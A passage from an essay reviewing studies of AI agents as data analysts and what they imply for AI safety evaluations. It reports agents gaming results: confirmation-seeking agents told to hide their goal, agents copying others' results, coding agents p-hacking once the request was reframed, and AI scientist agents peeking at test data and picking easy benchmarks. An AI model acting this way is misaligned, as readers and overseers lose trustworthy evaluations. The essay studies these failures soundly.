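Agentic Bootstrap partly answers the objection that a share of specifications isn't a probability. Its paths come from a random process that other researchers can rerun, so an m-value is a probability under that process. Whether it also applies to the analyses that competent people would choose depends on how closely the process matches their choices.

The resemblance is open to doubt, partly because the agents are instructed to vary their choices systematically and not to settle on one method early, which is not how most researchers work. The result also depends on the mix of roles given to the agents. Suppose a claim is matched or exceeded by 7% of the paths from agents who share its author's belief, 1.5% of those from neutral agents and 0.5% of those from agents with the opposite belief. The one-sided m-value is 0.03 with equal numbers of each and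 0.015 with neutral agents alone, and neither mix is obviously the right one.

Listing gives every specification in the grid the same weight, whether it is standard practice or something hardly anyone would do. Near-copies of an option can therefore shift the survival rate, just as near-copies of a judge shifted the share of specifications that favored release. Sampling doesn't remove this problem, because an option that agents happen to choose often gets more weight. In both methods, an option that no agent produces has no influence.

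Sampling also depends partly on a list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that the agents in Agentic Bootstrap varied their analyses along seven kinds of choice that the researchers had fixed beforehand, such as the outcome measure, the sample and the control variables. The agents could invent options within each kind, but had little reason to consider other kinds.

A list makes it possible to see which choice is responsible. A grid combines every option of one fork with every option of the others, so any difference in survival rates between two outcome definitions is due to the definition alone. Sampled paths lack this balance. An agent that chooses one measure of immigration may also tend to choose a certain set of countries, and a statistical model is then needed to separate the two effects. Miao and colleagues fitted such a model and found that measuring the number of immigrants already in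 a country favored negative conclusions, while measuring new arrivals favored positive ones.

Miao and colleagues suggest extending their method to evaluations of AI models, where the choice of benchmark or metric can change a conclusion, but their experiments covered only social science, health and biology. For a safety evaluation, the better method probably depends on which analytic choice is being varied. There are three or four reasonable ways to treat unparsed answers, so an evaluator can list them all. The wording of a judge model's instructions, which mattered so much in Zhang's experiment, has too many reasonable versions to list, but an evaluator could have agents write a few hundred and see how widely the rates vary.

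## The view that AI analysts add hidden choices

The agents that map a multiverse can also search it for a convenient result. If a developer runs an AI analyst 20 times and publishes one of the reports, readers see what looks like a single careful analysis. On this view, using agents adds new choices: how the user words the request, which model and scaffold carry it out, and how many finished runs the user discards. Published reports seldom mention these choices. *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, raised an early version of the worry. It noted that a chatbot seems to accept whatever data a user pastes in, which can make problems with the data seem solved when they are only harder to see.

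Most of the experiments on this question use data from social science, so applying them to safety evaluations is again an inference.

### Reruns, models and prompts

Suppose the invented developer gives its 200 stored answers to an AI analyst and asks for the harmful rate, but doesn't specify the scoring rule. If the analyst is equally likely to choose any of the six specifications, it has a one-in-three chance of reporting a pass. If the developer runs the analysis up to five times, stopping at the first pass, it has an 87% chance of getting one. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that believes its model is safe will tend to suspect a mistake and rerun the analysis when the model fails, but accept a pass without rechecking it.

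AI analysts can get different results from the same instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the routine task of writing code to merge 12 yearly files of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, and test whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls randomness) ten times, for 480 attempts. Estimates differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero.

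The differences came mainly from preparing the data. For example, some scripts left out files, and others differed in how they broke ties between records or handled missing department names. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few found one. The models couldn't inspect their code's output and revise the code, so a full agent might vary less, but it would still vary. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and found sizable nonstandard errors, partly because the agents measured the same concept in different ways.

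Each model also tends to analyze data in its own way, and the scaffold it runs in can affect the results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published social science results. GPT-5.4 did better in the OpenCode scaffold than in two others because it processed much more text there. A report that names only the model would omit the scaffold's effect.

The wording of the prompt is the easiest analytic choice to exploit. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) warn that a researcher can adjust the prompt, the model's settings or the output format until the desired result appears. Baumann and colleagues showed how often such a search succeeds when a model only labels texts. An AI analyst also chooses the sample, the variables and the statistical test, so the prompt can influence more of the analysis.

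### Five thousand analyses of three questions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how far a prompt can steer a whole analysis. They used the red-card data, a trial of AI coding help, and US election surveys. With the surveys, they asked whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that match their stated ideology more closely. They fixed the estimand for each question in advance, so the AI agents couldn't disagree because they were estimating different quantities.

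Four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, analyzed each data set under five personas. A separate AI auditor then read each run's full transcript and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty.

| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
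| Neutral | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true, and a journal submission depends on this analysis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do the same, maximize the evidence by any means, and don't mention this in the report | 57% |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the skeptical one, by between 34 percentage points (in the TV-news data) and 66 points (in the coding data). Mild framing had little effect, with only modest differences between the skeptical and enthusiastic personas. Similarly, analysts' prior beliefs had little visible effect in the red-card experiment. But the agents also disagreed without encouragement, and in the TV-news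 data even analyses that passed the audit gave results in opposite directions, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and whether to pool election years.

The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed but did not close the gap between personas. It also protects less than the rejection rates suggest, because the auditor judges each run separately. If 43% of strongly confirmation-seeking runs pass, someone who makes five independent attempts has a 94% chance of getting at least one past the auditor, and can then delete the other four.

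The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected that model's runs least often (18%, against 48% for Qwen3 Coder). Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but the experiment can't rule out that the auditor favored work like its own. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent confused which direction of effect supported the hypothesis, and the auditor didn't reliably notice. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with a rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

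### METR's trial of AI coding help

The coding data are the closest of the three to an AI evaluation. They come from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

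Bertran and colleagues asked their agents whether AI help increases the time a task takes. They describe this as the reverse of the original study's hypothesis, though it matches METR's finding. They also thought the trial was too recent for the models to have learned its result in training.

This randomized trial produced the largest gap between personas, even though experiments held up better than observational studies in Aczel and colleagues' sample of published research. This is probably because the original result was only just significant. When a confidence interval starts at 2%, a slightly noisier analysis or a slightly smaller estimate will no longer support the hypothesis. Even with the estimand fixed, the agents had to decide how to model differences between developers, what to do with recorded times of zero, and which features of a task to adjust for. The audit also made the most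 difference here, so many of the confirmation-seeking analyses of these data were probably bad.

METR's later work has exposed problems that no reanalysis of the 2025 data could have found. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

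METR considers these estimates very weak evidence about the size of the change and thinks they are probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. An AI analyst could run thousands of specifications on the resulting data without learning anything about the tasks that developers never submitted.

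METR has since tried other methods, including a survey published in May (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. Value differs from speed, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the estimates. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how far people's impressions had differed from measured times.

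METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants did not choose their task. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This design avoids the problem of missing tasks, but it compares a newer model with an older one, not work with and without AI as the first trial did.

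Outsiders can't always repeat such an analysis. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusion depended on judgments that readers mostly can't make for themselves.

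### How a stated belief shapes a search

Bertran and colleagues' strongest effects came from prompts that explicitly asked for a particular answer. Miao and colleagues found that stating a belief can be enough to affect the results. They gave Claude Code agents a short paragraph expressing an opinion, such as a view for or against immigration, then the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously. No prompt asked for a particular result. The four questions concerned immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Twenty agents took each side of each question, producing 160 final reports.

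The two sides differed on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. That comparison is limited because the human figure comes from a single experiment whose evidence on ideology is disputed, and because Miao and colleagues classed the human teams by whether they believed the hypothesis, not by their attitude to immigration. But the gap between the agents doesn't depend on the human benchmark, since the agents received their beliefs at random and everything else stayed the same.

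The two sides differed far more in statistical significance among agents than among human teams. The gap between their average Z statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) was 5.7 for agents and 0.6 for humans. To see how much of the disagreement came from the data, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The agents' estimates still differed between the two sides by 0.008 in the expected direction, about 40% of the original gap in estimates.

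The logs show that the two sides' estimates were nearly identical in the first of the ten rounds and moved apart as the agents saw how each choice affected the result. For example, two agents got almost the same negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them and decided to adjust for country. Either response would look reasonable in a paper. At the end, each agent chose one of its 100 specifications to report, and tended to choose one that suited its belief.

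This may explain why a stated belief mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Their skeptical and enthusiastic agents were not told to fit 100 specifications. Only the confirmation-seeking prompts called for an exhaustive search, and those were the prompts that changed the results. If searching turns a belief into a biased result, a developer creates the conditions for bias by telling an agent that the developer's model is probably safe, then asking it to try many scoring methods and choose the best. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models and outcome measures.

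A reader would have had trouble spotting the bias in individual reports. A model from another company reviewed a summary of each analysis and passed 137 of the 160 (86%). It passed analyses from opposing sides at similar rates. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields assessed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Each run cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes, so someone could produce many such reports and publish the one that best suited their purpose.

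Those pass rates are weaker evidence of sound methods than they appear. The reviewers saw summaries about as detailed as a typical publication, so they couldn't catch errors in the code. They also agreed with one another only a little better than chance. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, which is about the agreement expected if two reviewers passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random. The reviews therefore show that biased searches can produce reports that most reviewers accept, but not that all the accepted analyses were good.

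### Asking for significance

Users may also ask an agent directly for a significant result. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested this with data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both coding agents refused direct requests for significant results and described them as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger for studies whose design left more analytic choices open.

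This is awkward for supporters of automated multiverse checks because a multiverse analysis also tries many specifications to report uncertainty, so the agents had good reason to accept the request. Whether the search is honest depends on what the user later publishes, which the agent can't control.

Balani and Panda's own experiment, from September 2026, tested the last step, in which a model explains results someone else calculated. They wrote four summaries of invented results: a real effect, an apparent effect that failed a robustness check, convincing evidence of no effect, and a sample too small to settle the question. They paired each summary with four requests: a neutral one, one for honesty, one for brutal criticism, and one for any sign of significance. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination, 480 in all, and an AI judge compared them with the correct interpretation.

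Under the neutral request, the model misstated the findings in only one of 120 reports. When the effect was real and the request demanded brutal criticism, 97% of reports wrongly cast doubt on it. When the sample was too small and the request sought significance, all 30 reports were wrong. Most declined to claim an effect but overcorrected by describing the result as a clean or credible null. Balani and Panda say these two combinations account for nearly all the factual errors, but in their figures, 70% of reports on the small sample were also wrong under brutal criticism. No request produced a factual error when the summary showed a failed robustness check.

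A safety evaluation with too few test items has the same problem as the small sample of 24 cases. If a model gives no harmful answers to 24 requests, its true harmful rate could still be as high as about 12%. A report that called this a clean result would mislead readers, even if every number in it was correct. Balani and Panda's findings come from one model's accounts of invented data, scored by an AI judge, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

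### When agents do AI research

Evidence from AI research itself is scarcer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a broader task, and the answer is harder to verify. A reader who had only an agent's write-up of a safety evaluation would often have nothing to check it against.

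Agents can make a result look better before they write it up. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh describes tests of two systems that carry out research projects. The systems looked at test data during development and picked easy benchmarks. An auditor can identify looking at test data as an error, but the choice of benchmark is harder to judge because researchers usually have several reasonable options. A safety evaluator who let an agent choose the test items would face the same problem.

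### What the logs can and can't reveal

Defenders of AI analysts reply that agents leave a record of their work, which people usually don't. A researcher who tries ten regressions and reports one rarely documents the rest. Software can store every specification an agent fits, the agent's reasons for it, and its final choice. Miao and colleagues needed such logs to trace the effect of a belief round by round, and they argue that AI makes selective analysis easier both to do and to detect.

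The choices recorded in the AI analysts' logs were also more closely related to their conclusions than the human immigration teams' catalogued choices were to theirs. Given only a description of the specifications, a statistical model ranked a random positive estimate above a random negative one 92% of the time. The model would probably do worse on a new analyst's work, since specifications from one agent's run resemble one another and the test doesn't appear to have kept them together when splitting the data. Still, an auditor with the logs could check whether an agent had favored choices that led to one answer.

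Good documentation may also leave agents less to decide. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts one human team's written specification from the red-card experiment and let them depart from it where they thought this was justified. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's, and the choices the team hadn't documented didn't change the conclusion. Kohler and colleagues' results also support this, since most of their agents' errors came from papers that described their methods incompletely. But the red-card test covered only one team's specification, and the study is so well known that the models had probably learned its findings in training.

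This is a reason for the invented developer to write down, before any agent starts, whether it uses the strict or broad reading, how it treats unparsed answers and which averaging rule it applies. Reruns would then show whether the written rule determines the harmful rate, but not whether it was the right rule.

Logs are also useful only to people who receive all of them. The strongly confirmation-seeking agents were instructed not to mention their goal in the report, so a reader would need the prompt to discover it. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their exact prompts along with their data and code. But if a developer does 20 runs and deletes 19, even a complete log of the remaining run won't show that the others existed. Someone other than the developer would have to start the runs, or at least count them.

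Thomas and colleagues suggest another remedy in their title, preregistering for the next language model. Researchers would commit to their prompt and settings before the model that will produce the result is available, so they couldn't tune them to that model. A safety evaluator could do this with its AI analyst or judge model, though a developer with a release date may not be able to wait for the next model.

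## Do AI agents find the choices that matter?

If no agent considers an option, readers can't tell that it is missing, even with complete logs and preregistered prompts. Supporters of automated checks expect a capable agent to list most of the choices that could change a conclusion. Critics expect agents to share habits, which could lead a check with hundreds of specifications to leave out the one that matters. The evidence comes from finance and social science, so applying it to safety evaluations is an inference.

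### The pilot with 150 agents

Gao and Xiao's pilot experiment in *When AI Analysts Disagree* shows which analytical choices 150 Claude Code agents found without being given a list. Each agent received records of every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. For each of six market properties, the agent had to choose a measure, estimate the average yearly change and test whether the change differed from zero. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied other agents' results in trial runs.

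| Property | Width of the middle half of estimates (points per year) | Most influential fork | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
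| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread (what the trader who posted the price earns) | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both answers can be right because the fund's price rose over the decade, so fewer shares could trade for more money. Agents that chose the same meaning of "volume" got nearly the same answer.

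The choice that matters in measuring market efficiency is harder to notice. In an efficient market, past returns don't help predict the next one, so the correlation between successive returns should be zero. A change in that correlation from −0.04 to −0.02 is a rise if the analyst keeps the sign, but a fall if the analyst uses the absolute value. Agents that kept the sign got a median change of −0.6% a year, and those that dropped it got +1.6%.

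The agents found these forks by themselves, which supports the case for automated checks. But all 150 estimated the change by fitting a straight-line trend. The pilot imitates an experiment with 164 human teams, 58% of which instead averaged the relative changes from each period to the next. The two methods can give different results. If a measure goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the trend is flat, but the relative changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8%.

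Running more of the same agents would hardly help. If a method never appears in 150 independent attempts, the chance that the next agent will use it is probably below 2%. Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions may have encouraged agents to estimate trends, because they told agents to report an average yearly change in percentage points and test whether it differed from zero.

### Each model's habits

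The two Claude models in the pilot usually measured market efficiency in different ways. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used correlations between returns, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short periods. A developer who ran only Opus agents would not have seen the choice between absolute and signed correlations.

Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. Of these, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the volume estimates therefore spanned only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for Claude. The one Codex agent that used dollars got +5.8%, close to the Claude agents' result, so the choice of unit mattered just as much, but only one run revealed it. If one Codex agent in 35 chooses dollars, there is a 75% chance that none of ten runs will use them.

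The two companies' models produced nearly identical estimates when the measure left little room for interpretation. Both estimated a yearly change of −6.2% in the quoted spread, and their estimates for volatility were +2.9% and +3.1%.

Miao and colleagues found that a different company's model produced similar m-values, which suggests that models' habits matter less. However, their instructions named the kinds of choice to vary, which may have overridden those habits. In a safety evaluation, an AI analyst might habitually count unparsed answers as safe. A developer who ran it 50 times could see similar rates of harmful answers each time and conclude that the choice of analysis made no difference.

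### Comparing agents with human teams

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, offer a closer comparison with people. They had GPT-5.2 write 158 separate analyses of the data and hypotheses that the 164 human teams had worked on, using the same project materials. They then assigned each human and AI analysis to a path through one multiverse, built from the forks in the human study. For the hypothesis about market efficiency, the choices were as follows:

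| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Fit a trend | 36% | 100% |
| Work with daily values | 32% | 1% |
| Remove or limit outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out the opening and closing of trading | 24% | 0% |
| Use a variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

The prompt included an example in which a measure goes from 1 to 2, a yearly change of +100%. If anything, this example favors relative changes, which most human teams used. So wording that favors trends probably doesn't fully explain why agents prefer trends. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

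A simpler explanation for the lack of data cleaning may be that GPT-5.2 had no access to the confidential data. It wrote code from a description and a few sample rows, and revised the code when it failed to run or gave incomplete results. Human teams could look at the data and notice odd values. An agent with the same access might have removed more outliers.

Missing an option can help an agent. Huang and colleagues explain that compounding daily relative changes over a year biases the estimate, and that this accounts for much of the long tail in the human results. GPT-5.2 avoided the bias because it never used relative changes. Although it made a narrower set of choices than the human teams, the middle half of its reported estimates spanned a smaller range than theirs for only three of the six hypotheses. The range was equally wide for one and wider for two.

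Their comparison measures how much of the human multiverse GPT-5.2 covered. It can't reveal options that only GPT-5.2 would have tried, because it assigns every AI analysis to the closest option on the human list.

A rougher comparison on the red-card data also found less variety among agents. For *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored how strongly each supported the hypothesis, from 0 to 100. Codex agents scored their own conclusions on the same scale. Similar shares scored above 50 (76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents'), but the agents' scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. Two-fifths of the agents' prompts opened with a strong opinion for or against the hypothesis, which should have widened the spread of the agents' scores.

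### When agents try more than people do

Agents looked less narrow in a study that let them fit any number of specifications. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compares 20 randomly chosen human teams with 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on the immigration question. Claude Code averaged 53 specifications per run and Codex 18, while the human teams averaged 16. The researchers coded 174 decisions in each specification, and no agent specification matched a human one on all of them.

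Agents and people each made choices that the other group rarely or never made. A quarter of the human teams used a multilevel model with country-years as groups, compared with one Claude Code run and no Codex runs. Human teams also varied the set of countries more. A quarter included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. This could matter because the choice of countries was one of the five choices that Borjas and Breznau linked to the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams.

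The agents proposed two checks that no human plan mentioned. Of the 20 Claude Code plans, 18 proposed dropping one country at a time to see whether the result held. Every agent plan proposed comparing different sources of immigration data. However, people may run checks that they don't write into a plan.

Codex fitted slightly more specifications than people did, but its specifications were much more alike. The researchers measured the similarity of two specifications by dividing the number of choices they shared by the total number of different choices in the two. The median similarity was 0.70 between Codex specifications, and about 0.45 both between human ones and between Claude Code ones. The study's conclusion that Codex matched human diversity is therefore truer of the number of specifications than of their content.

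These agents may have ranged more widely than those in the finance studies because their task was different. The finance agents had to report one estimate per hypothesis, so each may have used its usual method. An agent preparing a multiverse check is asked for every plausible option. For the ten management papers, such agents listed between 10 and 28 decisions per paper. The pilot therefore doesn't show that multiverse agents would have left out relative changes, and Gao and Xiao didn't test this.

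An important option can also go untested after an agent lists it, because the final grid varies only a few decisions and an agent picks them before seeing any results. The agent has to predict which decisions will affect the result, and agents may not be good at this kind of forecast. Rewolinski and colleagues asked a supervising agent how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer than the one it was reviewing. The correlation between its forecasts and what other runs found was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on data with all relationships removed.

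### Two lists for the same ten papers

Gao and Xiao also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat their whole procedure on the ten papers without seeing the first set of forks. They report that the two runs' ratings agreed on 221 of the 334 options that appeared on both lists, or 66%. This figure is a poor measure of coverage because it leaves out any option that only one model proposed. It could be 66% whether the second list missed five important options or 50.

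Agreement was higher on statistical methods (74%) than on what to measure and whom to include (60%). This is a concern because the lower-agreement group includes the definition of the outcome, which was the most influential choice more often than any other in Gao and Xiao's larger finance study.

Paper I shows how much a missing option can change the result. It compares groups before and after a policy that different places adopted at different times. The first run found that the groups were already diverging before the policy, by nearly as much as the published effect, so it added a control for separate trends to every specification. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed that control. The paper's conclusion held in 10% of the specifications in the first run's grid and 46% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

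Gao and Xiao attribute the difference to the missing control, but the two runs also used different significance tests, so the control may not account for all 36 points. Someone would have had to compare the two lists to notice the problem, because one grid always included the control and the other never did.

In every case that Gao and Xiao observed, a missing option made the conclusion look more robust, although leaving out an option that supports the conclusion would make it look less robust. They recommend combining lists from several models. This should work well where models have different habits, as in the choice between share volume and dollar volume. It would work less well for habits that models have in common, such as fitting trends, which the Claude agents in the pilot and GPT-5.2 in Huang and colleagues' study all did.

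The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many options both have missed. Suppose one model lists 20 important options, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both. The second model found half of the first model's options, so if the lists were independent, it would have found about half of all the important options. The total would then be about 30, and since the two lists together contain 25, both would have missed about 5. But models with similar tendencies produce more overlap than independent lists would, so the true total is probably higher.

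### Recovering forks from code

Researchers can also miss choices that agents do make. Bertran and colleagues recorded what their AI analysts did using a fixed list of categories for each data set. *ForkSCOPE* reports that the list for the red-card data had 21 categories, and that 33% of the 1,120 items recovered from 207 analyses fitted none of them. Many of those items may be trivial, but at least one decision outside the categories changed a conclusion. A robustness check that varied only the listed categories would have missed it.

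ForkSCOPE, a tool from researchers at Columbia University, starts from the agents' code instead of a fixed list. It has three main steps:

1. A language model sorts every line of each script into analytic decisions and routine code, such as loading files. It then links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it.
2. The model groups decisions that do the same thing into one option, even if the agents described them differently. Two decisions belong together if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did. In doubtful cases, the model keeps them apart.
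3. The model groups options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. An analyst can adjust for a player's position and also drop players without a skin-tone rating, so those options belong to different forks. Entering skin tone as a continuous score or as two groups is a single fork, because the main model can use only one.

A person reviews the groupings that the model can't resolve. Every fork is linked to the lines of code it came from, so the reviewer can check whether two options are in fact alternatives.

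ForkSCOPE examined 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agent analyses and 19 human ones and found 317 forks, most of which came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen forks came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, with a meaningful split between the options chosen. The choice of how to calculate standard errors most influenced whether an analysis supported the hypothesis.

These 17 forks predicted 26% of the variation in agents' verdicts but only 3% of the variation in effect size (measured as the log odds ratio). A list of common, disputed choices can therefore leave most of the disagreement unexplained, as it did in the immigration experiment.

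From the written reports alone, the tool could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. An auditor who wants to know how an AI analyst handled a set of safety scores would probably need the code as well as the report.

ForkSCOPE can't recover an option that no analysis used. If all the agents fit a trend, for example, their code won't include the option of using relative changes. Human analyses can supply some of the missing options. Adding the 19 human analyses changed the map only slightly, but they made up less than a tenth of the total, so this is weak evidence that agents and people face the same choices.

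### What would settle the question

Researchers can measure how often agents miss an important choice only in cases where the important choices are already known. Gao and Xiao call for a benchmark that includes sound findings, null results and analyses with deliberate weaknesses. Researchers could plant a choice with a known effect in each case and count how many of these choices the agents find.

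Rewolinski and colleagues have built part of such a test. They created artificial outcomes in which the real relationship explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation, and the agents' answers generally became more positive as the relationship grew stronger. They also ran agents 100 times on each of 11 real data sets and 100 times on versions with every column shuffled. A "yes" was well supported in only five of the data sets, although a single run could return a "yes" on any of the 11. These tests measure whether agents can tell a relationship from noise, but not whether they can find the choice that creates or hides it.

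Safety evaluators could plant choices that change the result more easily than most social scientists, because they can write the answers themselves. The invented developer could prepare 200 answers and garble the format of ten harmful ones, so that the verdict depends on how an analyst treats unparsed answers. It could also open some harmful answers with a warning, since such warnings misled the judges in the government institutes' multilingual test. An agent that checks the evaluation should find both problems. Adding choices that make no difference would show how often the agent raises false alarms.

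A test of how many planted forks an agent finds would have to be large. If an agent found 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 68% to 99%. The people who plant the forks may also overlook the same choices that agents do.

Human experts could reduce that risk by writing their own lists before the agents run. Huang and colleagues came close to this design by taking their forks from an earlier human study, but they compared those forks with the analyses that GPT-5.2 chose to run, not with all the options it could name. A better test would ask both experts and agents for complete lists, run every option that only one side proposed, and count how many change the conclusion. Counting only the matching options could rank the less useful agent higher, because an agent that names 19 of 20 options but misses the one that reverses a release decision is less useful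 than one that names 12 and includes it.

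## Who decides which analyses are valid?

Even with a complete list of options, someone has to decide which ones belong in the grid. The invented developer's model passes in two of its six specifications. One validator might reject dropping the unparsed answers, because garbled output could be more common when a request is dangerous. The model then passes in one of the remaining four. Another validator might reject the broad reading of harm because the limit was meant to cover only the strict kind. The model then passes in two of the remaining three. Both decisions are reasonable and neither involves rescoring any answers, but the survival rate is 25% under the first and 67% under the second.

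In Gao and Xiao's finance study, AI validators rated 69,189 options and rejected 21% of them. In 259 of the 324 papers, they excluded at least one of the authors' own choices, either by rating it invalid or by holding that decision fixed at another option. When another agent restored the authors' choices, the mean share of specifications supporting a claim rose only from 23% to 26%. That average could hide large changes in individual papers. The agents also used the same significance test both times, although validators have disagreed most about which test to use. The evidence comes mainly from management research and finance, so applying it to safety evaluations is an inference.

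### Ten papers assessed twice

*When AI Analysts Disagree* assessed ten management papers. Claude Opus 5 rated the options in the first run, and GPT-5.6 Sol then repeated the assessments, reaching the same overall verdict on six papers. Gao and Xiao then asked GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, to redo only the validation step for four papers, including three of the four on which the runs had disagreed.

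| Paper | Survival rate, first run | Survival rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of the disagreement | GPT-6 Astra's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Significance test | Approved none of the listed tests |
| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | Significance test | No test is informative with so few units |
| H | 0% | 38% | Significance test | Chose the same test as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| I | 10% | 46% | A control that GPT-5.6 Sol never listed | Not asked |

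For Paper B, the fourth paper GPT-6 Astra judged, all three models ruled that standard errors must be calculated at the level at which the treatment was assigned. That question has a settled textbook answer. The models disagreed where several tests are defensible for the same design.

Safety evaluators face a version of the Paper B ruling when their test items aren't independent. Suppose the developer's 200 requests are 20 distinct requests, each worded ten ways, and the scores for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the 7.0% harmful rate rises from 1.8 points to about 3.5. Validators would probably agree on that correction to the standard error.

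In the first run, 99% of the specifications for this outcome in Paper D had the published sign, and the test compared the real policy date with 50 earlier false ones. GPT-5.6 Sol ruled that the paper had too few treated and untreated units for any p-value to be informative, so no specification could count as support and the survival rate was zero. A survival rate of zero can therefore mean either that a claim failed every test or that no test could have supported it.

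The count of six agreements out of ten may also be too high. On Paper F, GPT-5.6 Sol tested only the secondary analysis, so its run didn't check the main result, which had survived in 67% of the first run's specifications. It also compared the signs with the wrong published direction, so Gao and Xiao had to reverse its figures to make the comparison. On Paper B, both runs concluded that the direction holds and the significance is weak, but the survival rate was 9% in one and 30% in the other.

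For single options, outright contradictions were rare. The two runs rated 113 shared options differently, but only 17 of these were rated valid in one run and invalid in the other. For the rest, one of the runs gave the middle rating, "questionable".

### Paper H under two significance tests

Paper H's main claim is that the effect of a randomly assigned treatment differs between subgroups, which is called an interaction. The first run's validator chose randomization inference as the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose the wild cluster bootstrap.

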